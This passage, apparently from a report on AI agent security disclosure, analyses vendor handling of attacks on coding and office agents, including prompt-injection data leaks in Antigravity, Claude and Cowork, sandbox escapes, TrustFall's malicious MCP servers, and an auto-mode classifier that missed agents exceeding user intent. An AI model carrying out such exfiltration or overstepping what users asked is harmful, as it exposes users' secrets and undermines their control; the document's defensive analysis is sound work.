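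The entries also left out information that a developer would have needed when deciding how to use Antigravity that week. Google did not list affected versions or give a workaround for leaks. It also did not mention that the agent could use any connected MCP tool without asking the user first, a basic control that Rehberger considered missing. He told users to turn off automatic commands and disable dangerous tools. Developers could easily have missed the list because Google published it on its site for bug hunters. When they first opened Antigravity, they saw a general warning about data leaks.

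The first entry originally described leaks through Markdown, a text format that can include images. On 25 November, Google extended it to cover tool use and "other means". Widening an entry after a report is what a vendor should do at the third step. But Mindgard says Google made the change without notice, and Mindgard had to compare screenshots to establish what the entry had covered when Google rejected its report. A dated note describing the change would have made that comparison unnecessary.

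*Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) showed that Antigravity could still send a secret key to an outside server through a displayed image in June 2026, seven months after Google listed such leaks as a known issue. Google may have closed other routes since then, but a vendor can't go on indefinitely describing a danger as awaiting a fix. It should set a date to review each known issue. If it no longer expects to repair one, it should move that issue to the accepted risks and tell users what to do instead.

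### The report Google paid for

In January 2026, Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security reported that a prompt injection could run an attacker's code in Antigravity with Secure Mode on. CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google’s Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* describes Secure Mode as Google's highest security setting for its agents. It was supposed to restrict network access, prevent writing outside the project and run every command in a sandbox.

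*Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how Antigravity's restrictions applied to shell commands but not to a built-in tool for finding files. Antigravity passed the tool's search text to another program without checking it, so an attacker could use it to run their own code. Google received the report on 7 January, accepted it on 24 January, marked it as fixed on 28 February and awarded a bounty on 26 March.

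The attack began with prompt injection, as P1njc70r's and Swanda's had, but it also broke a limit that Google had published. Google hasn't explained the award in these terms, and the flaw was also easier to accept because it was an ordinary programming error with an ordinary repair. Still, a researcher could have predicted from the description of Secure Mode that this finding would count as a vulnerability. The same reasoning applies to a report by ndevtk, who found that in Secure Mode the agent could change a project's settings so that a command ran the next time the user opened the project. ndevtk cited Google's request for reports of attacks that worked with automatic commands off, and pointed out that Microsoft's VS Code, on which Antigravity is built, asks the user before an agent edits settings files.

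Google had a better reason to reject a finding in Lumia Security's *The Space Race*. A malicious program already on the user's machine could steal a login token and give Antigravity commands as the user, but Google's policy excludes purely local attacks. Lumia replied that security software would attribute the damage to Antigravity and might not find the malicious program. That is worth telling administrators, but it doesn't oblige Google to protect a user from software that already runs with the user's permissions.

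### Claude's data leak and the word "safety"

Anthropic had made a similar mistake a month before Antigravity's release. Its Claude chat product can run code in a sandbox, whose default network setting was labelled "Package managers only", meaning the services from which programmers download software components. But the setting also allowed connections to Anthropic's own API. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger shows that a hostile document could make Claude collect a user's private data, including past conversations, and upload it to the attacker's Anthropic account.

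Rehberger reported this on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as explicitly out of scope, calling it a model safety issue. He objected: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." On 30 October, after he had published the attack, Anthropic confirmed that data leaks of this kind were in scope and said a "process hiccup" had led it to close the report by mistake.

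Anthropic's disclosure policy that month helps to explain the error. It covered technical vulnerabilities such as misconfigurations, but excluded "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and content issues with the model's responses. It didn't mention prompt injection. Someone who classified the report by its first step, hostile text fooling a model, could have put it under the exclusion. But the result was private data leaving through a network setting, which fits the policy's description of a misconfiguration much better.

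Anthropic had published the general risk on a support page, *Create and edit files with Claude*, which warns that an attacker could trick Claude into sending data from a conversation to third parties, and tells users to watch Claude and stop it if it uses data unexpectedly. This is an accepted-risk entry, but the label on the default setting suggested a narrower connection than Claude had. A user could read the warning, choose package managers only and reasonably think the risk had become small.

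The page also has errors that would mislead someone acting on it. It gives two different network defaults for the Team plan. It states that turning off network access "eliminates this risk entirely", but then notes that data can still leave through MCP connections.

Anthropic accepted the report but did not fix the flaw quickly. In January 2026 it released Cowork, an agent for office work built on the same foundations as Claude Code, and PromptArmor demonstrated the same kind of leak in it. According to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026), the researchers described the earlier flaw as "acknowledged but not remediated". Anthropic advised users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork and to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* quotes the objection that it is unfair to ask this of people who aren't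 programmers, and notes that Anthropic also encouraged people to let Cowork organise their desktops. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic later confirmed plans to change Cowork's virtual machine and how it interacts with the programming interface.

Once Anthropic had accepted the October report, it should have listed the leak as a known issue and repeated the entry for any new product with the same weakness. Instead, Cowork's first users received general advice to be vigilant, which suits a risk that nobody can remove. But Rehberger had already suggested closing this route by letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

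### Weighing the reasons

Vendors reject many of these reports on the grounds that the user consented, as Anthropic did with a report about Claude Code's trust dialog. This argument is somewhat persuasive when the user chose a clearly described setting, as in Anthropic's rule on auto-accept-edits mode. It fails when the user agreed to something else. In the attack by Odson and Morris, Antigravity asked for approval to generate a "visual debug token" but didn't show the command that would read the user's secrets or the address that would receive them. The victim in their scenario was careless, having told the agent to do whatever an unfamiliar web page said, but the prompt would not have revealed the attack to a careful user either.

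A vendor can also rely on consent only if the user is paying attention. In its test, PromptArmor accepted Antigravity's recommended settings, which let the agent decide when to ask for a review. Google also promoted a screen for running several agents at once, most of them in the background. A vendor that sells unattended work can't expect users to catch an attack by watching.

The second common reason is that no single change would fix the problem. Odson and Morris largely agree, writing that "there is no single line of code to patch here." Closing one route by which data can leave may also leave others open, and Rehberger suspected that other addresses on Claude's approved list could be used the same way. But in nearly all of these cases the vendor could have limited the damage. Antigravity could have shown the real command and destination in its prompt, and Google could have shortened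 the list of approved sites. A vendor is entitled to refuse responsibility for the whole class of attacks and still close each route it learns about.

Refusing duplicate reports is the easiest of the vendors' practices to justify. P1njc70r and Rehberger both reported leaks through images within days of Antigravity's launch, and paying everyone who notices the same weakness would waste money. But an outsider can't check a vendor's claim that it already knew about a weakness. Google at least linked to its list, which let Mindgard show that its own finding was different. Where the earlier report is private, the vendor can give its date and describe the harm in one sentence.

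Researchers complain that users never learn about refused reports, since vendors send the refusals privately. Some of the researchers' evidence comes from companies that sell AI security products and benefit from alarming customers, but the complaint doesn't depend on their motives. Refusals also reduce the warning vendors get before publication. Swanda published six days after reporting, because Google had called the matter out of scope, and PromptArmor gave no private notice.

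### When the vendor disputes a CVE

The researchers also complain that a refused report leaves no identifier that anyone can track. Most software flaws get one from the CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue that security tools and administrators use to find out which flaws affect their systems. Prompt injection flaws can qualify, and The Hacker News lists one in Microsoft's Copilot Studio as CVE-2026-21520. An attacker could use it to obtain sensitive data by filling in a form.

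Several hundred organisations assign CVE numbers, and many of them are vendors, such as Google, that cover their own products. A researcher normally asks the vendor's numbering authority first. If it refuses because it doesn't consider the finding a vulnerability, the researcher can take the case to the organisation that oversees that authority or to an authority of last resort, either of which may disagree with the vendor. The CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability includes behaviour that lets someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy, so a finding can qualify even if the vendor made no security promises.

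A vendor can dispute a published CVE record. The authority that assigned the CVE number reviews the evidence, and either side can appeal its decision. If the disagreement continues, the record stays public with the tag "disputed" and can include the vendor's explanation. The tag doesn't mean that the vendor is right. If the authority concludes that there was no vulnerability, or that the record duplicates another, it marks the record "rejected" and keeps the number so that nobody reuses it.

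A disputed record is often the fairest result for a report like Mindgard's. Administrators can look up the behaviour by the record's number, read both positions and decide whether it matters to them. However, scanning tools may raise alerts about behaviour the vendor will never change, and staff then have to investigate each one.

The catalogue still has gaps. Lisichkin gives a CVE number for Pillar's earlier finding in the Cursor editor but none for the Antigravity flaw, although Google accepted and fixed it. The AI Incident Database lists Swanda's account as report 6703, but that number identifies an article, so scanners can't match it to an installed version of Antigravity. CVE is also unsuited to a general accepted risk, because each record is supposed to describe a particular vulnerability in a particular product.

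The mail assistant's vendor can fill that gap itself by giving every accepted risk a permanent number. If the omission of messages from summaries becomes AR-4, the vendor can reply to the next researcher who reports it by citing AR-4, its date and its exact wording. A researcher who has found something worse can then use that wording to show that AR-4 doesn't cover it.

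## Warning users inside the product

An owner who never opens the vendor's security page will not read AR-4, however well it is worded. If the contract leaves part of a risk to the owner, the vendor has to explain that risk in the product while the owner can still choose differently.

### Four places for a warning

The vendor can write a documentation page, put a label on a setting, show a dialog just before something risky happens, or offer a safer mode in which the risky features don't work. The mail assistant's vendor could use any of them for the risk that a contact obtains private information through an automatic reply:

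| Form | Who sees it | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation page | People who go looking, mostly administrators and researchers | Before installing, or after something has gone wrong | Read the full entry and plan around it |
| Label on "Reply to contacts automatically" | Anyone who opens the settings | While looking at the setting | Turn it off |
| Dialog before a reply with an attachment | The owner, if they are at the screen | Just before the reply goes | Check the attachment, then send or cancel |
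| Safer mode that only saves drafts | Owners who know they need it, or everyone if it is the default | Once, when choosing the mode | Give up some convenience and close this route |

These forms differ most in how well they protect someone who reads nothing. A documentation page leaves that person exposed. So does the label in this example, because automatic replies are on by default and an owner can accept the risk without opening the settings. With a dialog, a hurried owner usually gets whichever answer the vendor made the default. A safer mode protects careless owners only if the vendor turns it on for them.

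Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* explains that when a developer trusts a project in this code editor, the trust extends to any MCP servers the project defines, so developers should review those definitions first. This is good advice, and its level of detail suits a documentation page, but developers have to find it before they click to trust a project. Microsoft's page on agents in Windows has the same weakness.

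Zed, another code editor, instead opens every project in a restricted mode, because a project's settings can cause the editor to install and start other programs, including MCP servers. Users can choose to lift the restrictions. A developer who ignores that choice stays protected but goes without some features.

### OpenAI's Elevated Risk labels

In February 2026 OpenAI began putting the same "Elevated Risk" label on a short list of existing features in ChatGPT, its Atlas browser and Codex. The features involve network access, and the label means that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address their risks. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, the most common of these risks is prompt injection. The label always appears with an icon of an exclamation mark inside a shield.

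The example in both the announcement and the help page is network access for Codex, which lets the coding agent look up documentation online. The label appears on the screen where a developer turns this access on, next to an explanation of what will change, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate. The developer can also limit Codex to particular sites and types of request on the same screen. This is a good place for a warning because the developer can act on it immediately.

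Neither document lists the other labelled features, so an administrator who finds a feature without a label can't tell whether OpenAI considers it safer or hasn't assessed it yet. With a dated list, administrators could tell, and could also see when each label was added or removed.

OpenAI's condition for removing a label is vague. In the announcement, OpenAI promises to remove it once security advances "have sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use". On the help page, OpenAI says only that it "may" remove the label once it determines that the risks are "reasonably mitigated for users". Both versions leave the decision to OpenAI, and neither specifies an attack success rate or a test. By contrast, an outsider could check the condition set by the mail assistant's vendor, which promised to delete its entry when the mail program itself could keep private text out of replies.

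Some customers will have kept a feature off because of its label, and they will reasonably take the label's removal as a sign that they can turn the feature on. Removing a label also has legal consequences, since OpenAI offers labelled features outside its standard warranties. Whenever OpenAI removes a label, it should publish its evidence and state whether it has added an enforced control or has only measured fewer successful attacks.

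### What Lockdown Mode switches off

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode together with the labels. It was first available to organisations, and personal accounts began to get it in June. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page current in December 2026, describes these effects:

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only, so results may be old or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web, but users can still upload and generate them |
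| Deep research (long research tasks) and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | Users cannot give it network access |
| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse, but can work on files the user uploads |
| Connected apps on personal and small-business accounts | No live access to outside services, and no changes made through apps, where these conflict with the mode's protections |
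| Connected apps in managed workspaces | Whatever the administrator allows |
| Memory, file uploads and sharing of conversations | Unchanged |
| Network access in Codex | Unchanged |

A product may restrict images because displaying one from the web sends a request to the server that hosts it, and the request can carry data, as researchers showed with Antigravity.

To steal data through prompt injection, an attacker has to fool the model and then get the data out. Lockdown Mode does little to prevent the first step, so hostile instructions in an uploaded file or a stored web page can still reach ChatGPT and make its answer wrong. The mode addresses the second step by limiting the requests that leave OpenAI's systems. These limits are enforced even if the model is completely fooled, so OpenAI can promise without qualification that browsing in this mode sends no live request outside its network.

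Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode because its limits don't depend on AI systems that a devious enough attack could subvert. He also concluded that if some people need the mode, ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined enough attempt to steal data.

Even so, OpenAI does not guarantee that Lockdown Mode prevents data from leaving. It warns that some risk may remain from enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features, and new techniques. This is consistent with its firmer promise about browsing, because each limit can be reliable on the route it covers even if some routes have not been identified.

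Apps are the most obvious remaining route in a managed workspace, because the mode does not automatically disable them all. OpenAI advises administrators to enable only apps they trust, and to let an app make changes only if they are confident that no attacker could see the result. An administrator might let ChatGPT add an entry to a private calendar, for example, but not post a comment on a public website. Letting a trusted app read data is less risky because reading changes nothing, but an attacker could still try to send that data out by another route. OpenAI's advice is more useful than a general warning to "be careful with apps" because administrators can apply it to one action at a time.

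Network access in Codex is the one feature OpenAI names as carrying an Elevated Risk label, and Lockdown Mode does not affect it. OpenAI states this twice on the help page, but developers who have just turned on a setting called "Lockdown Mode" may not look for exceptions. A note about this exception in the confirmation dialog would reach more of them.

Users of personal accounts can also turn the mode off for a single chat. Offering this option is probably wise, because someone who needs live search results might otherwise turn the mode off for every chat. But the user then has to notice whether that chat contains anything private.

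### TrustFall and what a click authorises

Developers often download projects written by strangers and may open one in a coding agent before reading any of it. In *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report from the security company Adversa AI, Utevsky examined this risk in four agents that run in a terminal. In all four, a malicious project could start a program chosen by the attacker as soon as the developer accepted the trust dialog. The program ran as an MCP server with all of the developer's permissions, so it could read stored passwords and the source code of other projects. The attacker didn't have to fool the model, because the program started before the model had done anything.

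Utevsky compared the dialogs by what they disclose and which answer they select in advance:

| Tool | Mentions MCP servers? | Names each server? | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI (GitHub) | No | No | Trust |

Google's dialog was the most informative because it showed which servers were about to start, but pressing Enter had the same result in every tool.

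Anthropic disclosed more in Claude Code's dialog before version 2.1. The dialog warned that a project's MCP configuration could run code, and it let the developer trust the folder with MCP servers disabled. The newer dialog, presented as a "quick safety check", asks whether the developer created the project or trusts it, and no longer offers the option to disable MCP servers.

Anthropic reviewed the report and declined it as outside its threat model. According to Utevsky, Anthropic's position is that the trust dialog is the security boundary for a project's configuration, and that accepting it means consenting to all of that configuration. Anthropic had fixed an earlier flaw in which servers started before the dialog appeared, because that crossed the boundary, whereas a server that starts afterwards does not. Adversa accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but argues that the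 dialog doesn't tell users what they are authorising. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* reports that Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment before publication.

Anthropic's case is stronger than Adversa allows. The question in the dialog is sensible, and a developer who answers "yes" about a stranger's project has answered it wrongly. The dialog also includes a notice that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here", so it does mention running code. Running an unknown project without an agent can be just as dangerous. Developers may also pay more attention to a short question than to a list of unfamiliar program names.

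But the dialog's wording understates what happens. "Here" suggests the project's folder, whereas the server can reach everything the developer's account can. The sentence also describes what Claude Code will be able to do, which most people would take to mean later, when they ask for it. Someone might well accept the dialog so that Claude can check whether the project is safe, but the server will already be running by the time they type the request.

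Anthropic's position is harder to defend because Claude Code shows a separate warning for another setting. When a project's settings ask Claude Code to skip its permission checks, the warning appears in red, with "No, exit" as the default answer. A project that approves its own MCP servers triggers no such warning, although those servers can do harm without Claude taking any action. Anthropic replied that the two settings operate on different surfaces, and that the red warning is defence in depth on one of them. This may explain the engineering, but it gives users no reason to think a project is safer when no warning appears.

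Utevsky recommends that projects be unable to approve their own servers, that a separate dialog ask about servers and default to refusal, and that each new server require its own approval. He credits Cursor with coming close to a refusal default, but in his own comparison he lists its default as trust.

The argument from consent is weakest when nobody is present. Many teams run Claude Code automatically on a server to check proposed code changes, where no dialog appears. If a stranger proposes a change that adds an MCP server, that MCP server can start with access to the team's credentials. Anthropic could plausibly say the team consented when it set up the system only if the team knew what it was setting up, so the documentation has to give the warning that the dialog would have given. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in the documentation that non-interactive runs load a project's MCP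 servers without asking, and explained how to block them.

Administrators can prevent the problem by centrally disabling the automatic approvals on every machine they manage. Alex Polyakov, Adversa's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that he has rarely seen organisations do this. VentureBeat describes TrustFall as part of a pattern of reports in which Anthropic treated the user's decision to trust something as the security boundary. The more a vendor relies on that decision, the stronger its duty to describe it accurately to users. SecurityWeek calls it debatable whether uninformed consent is legal consent.

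### Changes since the report

In the November documentation, Anthropic describes an approval prompt for a project's MCP servers, separate from the trust dialog. The prompt doesn't settle the dispute, because Adversa complained about projects whose own settings supply the approval. The trust dialog appears only in folders the user hasn't yet trusted, so it can't warn them about a server that a colleague adds later.

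The entries for 30 October to 10 November in Anthropic's changelog list two changes to when Claude Code checks for trust and none to the dialog's wording. Another change is closer to what Adversa wanted. Claude Code keeps a list of recently blocked actions that users can approve afterwards, and it now blocks the approval if the user can't read the whole action, even if only because the terminal window is too short. A vendor could apply the same rule to every dialog that asks for consent.

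Mistral AI's coding agent, Vibe, has a trust dialog that lists the configuration files it found in a project. Mistral AI tells users that the dialog does not analyse these files, so they need to review them themselves. Few people will, but a developer who only wants to look around has little reason to click "trust". If the user declines, Vibe ignores the project's configuration, prints a warning and still applies the user's own settings. In Antigravity, by contrast, the agent would not work in an untrusted project, which gave people a strong reason to accept.

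### Whether people read the prompts

Claude Code's manual mode also asks for permission during the work, such as before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. If one in a hundred were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do read some dialogs. However, they may be rejecting plans because they disagree with the approach, which is easier to judge than a command's safety.

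Anthropic's study with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence because it measured what people did when a prompt was dangerous. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. For a sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval around their 13.6% refusal rate is about 12% to 16%.

Testers also refused less often as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the natural explanation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start, so the drop may overstate how much any one person's attention declined.

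The testers' situation could have biased the result in either direction. They worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be at home. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the study to support making auto mode the default. Even if real developers refused three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half.

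A vendor should therefore not count on repeated approvals to stop most attacks. The study did not compare a vague prompt with a specific one, so wording may still matter. Its rates also do not carry over directly to a trust dialog, which a developer sees once per folder rather than 50 times in a session. Utevsky believes developers click through generic trust prompts dozens of times a week, but he offers no measurements.

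Too many prompts can also lead people to turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users have either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Among active command-line users, 5% have written a rule that allows any shell command, and another 43% have rules that allow anything run through a general-purpose language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent. Some of that 43% must have thought they were allowing much less. Adversa found the same gap in understanding with the trust dialog.

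Anthropic's remedy is to ask users less often and let auto mode's classifier decide. The classifier makes a similar mistake about consent. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user wanted, and it let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to have its history overwritten. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, though the study with paid testers suggests that few people do, at least for long.

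### Rewriting a vague dialog

Suppose a coding agent opens a downloaded project that defines two MCP servers. A vague dialog would ask "Do you trust this folder?", with "Yes" already selected. A specific one might look like this:

> **This project includes two programs that can run on your computer**
>
> *db-lookup* runs `node tools/db.js`
>
> *docs-search* runs `python tools/search.py`
>
> If you allow them, they start immediately. They can read, change or send any file that you can open, including files outside this folder. We have not checked them.
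>
> **Open the project without them** (default)
>
> Choose which programs to start
>
> Close the project

The heading describes what will happen and leaves out the word "trust", because people may trust a project's author without wanting two programs to start. The dialog shows the commands as well as the names, since a malicious author can give a program any name. If a command is too long to display in full, the agent should not offer to start it. The default answer lets the developer keep working without starting the programs, so nobody has to accept them just to read the code.

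The agent should show this dialog only when a project defines such programs, and show it again only when one of them is added or changed. Most folders would then open without a prompt, which should help people take the dialog seriously when it appears. The drawback is that teams that share tools through their projects would have to answer it more often, though an administrator could prevent most of these prompts by approving the team's usual programs in advance.

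The commands in this version mean little to a beginner, and an expert can't tell from a command alone what is in the file it runs, so the default answer will protect more people than the explanation does. The vendor can measure how much the explanation adds by showing each version, with the same default answer, to a separate group of developers and counting how many start a planted program. With about 130 people in each group, the test would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 14% to 28%. The vendor should also ask participants afterwards which files the programs could have read, since someone can refuse out of habit without understanding the warning.

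No warning, however worded, helps when the agent runs on a server with nobody watching. In that case, the agent should start only programs on a list that the operator keeps outside the project.

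## Keeping the document true as the product changes

Suppose the mail assistant's vendor adds a calendar. The assistant can now create events, and the calendar emails an invitation to every guest. In the contract, the vendor still promises that no mail reaches a stranger until the owner confirms the address, but calendar invitations bypass that check. The promise is now false, even though nobody has changed the check or the contract.

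The vendor needs a list of changes that trigger a review of the security contract, and a rule that none of them ships until somebody has compared it with the contract's promises. Otherwise, the vendor is relying on somebody happening to notice when a change makes the document wrong.

### Events that reopen the contract

| Event | What to update | Whom to tell |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or connector | The boundary table, and any promise the new route gets around | Administrators before release, owners when they first turn it on |
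| Changed default | Every entry that depends on the setting, including who bears the loss | Everyone whose setting will change, before it changes |
| New model | Attack success rates, after repeating the tests | Administrators and researchers, and owners if the risk has grown |
| Weakened control | The promise that rested on it | Everyone who relies on it, before release |
| Repaired control | The known issue, with affected versions and what could have leaked | Everyone who ran an affected version, even if they have since updated |
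| New class of attack | The threat model, the test scenarios and the accepted risks | Everyone exposed, with any workaround |

The last event can make a contract out of date even if the product hasn't changed. After Rehberger's attack on auto mode, any promise that covered only prompt injection was out of date.

Claude Code's changelog has examples of most of the others. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic (2026) let separate Claude Code sessions send each other messages, even across a user's different machines. This created a new channel through which a session that has read a hostile web page could pass the page's instructions to one that hasn't. Three days earlier, Anthropic had started checking outgoing messages with auto mode's classifier. Claude Code also holds messages to sessions with bypassed permission checks until the user approves them. A contract would need a new row for the channel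 and both controls.

A vendor can change a user's model without the user choosing it. On 9 November Anthropic moved Pro and Max subscribers who had saved Fable 5.1 as their model to Fable 5.2, so an attack success rate measured on Fable 5.1 no longer described the model they were using. The models inside safeguards can change too. Auto mode's classifier normally runs on Sonnet 5, but according to Anthropic's *permission modes*, customers can now choose a different model for it, and miss rates measured with one model may not hold for another.

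The same day's changelog shows a control being weakened for mods, which are add-ons that the user installs or Claude writes. A mod's own tool calls no longer prompt the user, even if the user has written a rule that requires a prompt. In auto mode, mods that Claude writes also turn on without asking the user. Together, these changes may let a model under an attacker's influence get around such a rule, although rules that forbid an action outright still apply. Anthropic listed both among more than two dozen changes, including one about typefaces. In its security documentation later that month, Anthropic still told users of auto mode that their "explicit ask and deny rules still apply", and made no exception for mods.

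Anthropic deserves credit for publishing such a detailed log. But few users will find the two lines that affect their security in a list that long, so a vendor should keep a separate, much shorter log of changes to the security contract.

### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for Team customers. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve file writes and shell commands, which Anthropic called "a safe default". The company made auto mode generally available on 10 July, and on 7 August it announced that new sessions on its paid individual plans and its Team plan would start in auto mode from 14 August. In less than five months, the default changed from an enforced pause for the user's decision to a model-level defence.

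How much notice people got depended on their settings. Anthropic asked those who had chosen another default whether they wanted to switch, and left their setting alone if they declined. Nothing changed for teams whose administrator had fixed the mode. People who had never set a default started in auto mode. In a terminal, they saw a one-time notice at the top of their first auto mode session, with a link to the documentation. They could return to Manual mode with a keyboard shortcut or make it their default again.

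Anthropic announced the change, but it also changed the risk for some people who hadn't chosen that. They must have included users who knew about Manual mode and liked it. These users had no reason to select a setting they already had, so Anthropic had no record of their preference. Anthropic could have solved this by asking everyone once, as it asked people with a saved setting.

The August changelog doesn't list the new default among its additions and changes, so a user who relied on the log would probably have missed it. Until 28 August, someone who was typing when the question about switching appeared could apparently answer it by accident when they pressed Enter to send their prompt. Before version 2.1.302, an unattended run with no chosen mode could start in auto mode if, for example, the company had turned telemetry off. An administrator would be unlikely to expect a privacy setting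 to affect who approves commands, and nobody is watching an unattended run to see a notice.

Anthropic's main reason was that manual approval protects people poorly. *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) had already described it as fallible, and Anthropic's study with paid testers later supported that view. Auto mode would have blocked the dangerous command for 137 of the 143 testers who refused it, so even attentive users might lose little by using auto mode. Anthropic also wanted Claude to work for hours without interruption.

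Anthropic also offered evidence from real use. Among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison favours auto mode, but the people using that mode had chosen it and may have been doing different work. It also doesn't show how people would fare after Anthropic switched them to auto mode.

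When a product's default changes, its security contract has to change too, even if the new default makes most people safer. Anthropic's security page now lists six protections as applying only in Manual mode, including approval for most network requests and a prompt before commands that Claude Code can't fully analyse. The page states at the top that sessions normally start in auto mode, so the description is accurate. But a user who remembers the old list still has to notice that these six protections no longer apply by default.

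The change also undermines one of Anthropic's reasons for leaving a risk with the user. In May, its bounty policy made users responsible for any consequences of auto-accept-edits mode because they had turned it on. Auto mode also approves most edits in the working folder without sending them to the classifier, and many people now use it without having turned anything on. A vendor in this position should take responsibility for the risk or give a new reason for leaving it with the user.

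In later versions, Anthropic extended the default to every plan and cloud provider, except for organisations using its configuration for US health-privacy law. On 22 October it announced that most Claude apps would get the default the next week. Anthropic noted that its published data were specific to Claude Code. An office assistant has different tools and reads different material, so each app needs its own figures in the contract.

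### Sandbox fixes without an advisory

Claude Code's optional sandbox is supposed to block connections to any site the user hasn't approved. Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, has criticised Anthropic's handling of two flaws in it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that when users chose to block all outgoing traffic, the first flaw allowed connections to any site. Anthropic fixed this on 26 November 2025, 37 days after the sandbox became generally available. The second flaw could let data go to an unapproved site if the user's list of approved sites contained a wildcard, such as one covering every address under google.com. Anthropic released that fix on 31 March 2026, 162 days after the sandbox's release.

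The first flaw received a CVE number, but only for sandbox-runtime, a library that few Claude Code users know by name. The second received no CVE number and no mention in the release notes. Most users could have learned of it only from the press in May, about seven weeks after the fix. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* relayed SecurityWeek's warning in Thailand.

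Automatic updates will have closed the hole for many people, but an update can't undo the theft of a password. A developer who turned on the sandbox with a wildcard list on 1 December and installed the fix on 5 April was exposed for 125 days. During that time, a prompt injection could have sent out any credentials that code in the sandbox could read. The developer should replace those credentials and search the network logs for unfamiliar destinations. Without an advisory, they don't know that they need to replace anything, which settings mattered or which dates to search. By the time a news report appears, the logs may be gone. An administrator who installs updates by hand also has no reason to hurry if there is no advisory.

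Even the affected versions are unclear. Guan says version 2.1.90 fixed the problem, while Anthropic says 2.1.88 did. Lyons (2026) reports in *Even Claude agrees* that Guan doesn't dispute Anthropic's timeline, so 2.1.88 is probably right, but users shouldn't have to work this out from news stories.

Anthropic said its own team had found and fixed the second flaw before Guan reported it on 3 April, and closed his report as a duplicate. It added that the fix was a public change to the library's code, which "anyone can view". When Guan asked for a Claude Code CVE for the first flaw, Anthropic refused because the root cause was in the library.

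The first part of this answer justifies not paying Guan, but users were exposed regardless of who found the flaw. The public code change helps them very little, because attackers are much more likely than ordinary developers to read a security library's source code and work out what a change fixed. Anthropic's point about the root cause is better, because a second CVE for the same flaw might well have been a duplicate. But Anthropic could still have published a notice under Claude Code's name that cited the library's CVE number. Guan similarly told Lyons that vendors can reasonably differ over issuing CVEs, "but the advisory is a must".

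Anthropic does disclose some of its sandbox flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) covers one that let code inside the sandbox plant commands to run with full privileges at the next start. GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) appeared three weeks after the unannounced fix and concerns files written outside the workspace without the user's confirmation. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) followed in July and covers another escape. All three entries are filed under Claude Code's own package, while both of the flaws Guan criticised were in the library. Most likely, Anthropic's process for notifying Claude Code users didn't cover faults in a component, which would be easier to correct than a policy of not disclosing flaws.

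### What a clear advisory lets people do

A useful advisory can be short. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25723* (2026) explains that an attacker could bypass Claude Code's limits on writing files, including files outside the project. The attack required the "accept edits" feature to be on, so developers who never used it could tell they weren't affected. Users with automatic updates already had the fix, and everyone else needed to update.

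Anthropic also gave public notice of three flaws that the security company Check Point reported. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, give the dates:

| What a malicious project could do | Reported | Fixed | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run commands without further approval once the user accepted the trust dialog | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 29 August 2025 |
| Start programs before the user could answer the trust dialog | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 3 October 2025, as CVE-2025-59536 |
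| Obtain the user's API key before the user answered the dialog | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 21 January 2026, as CVE-2026-21852 |

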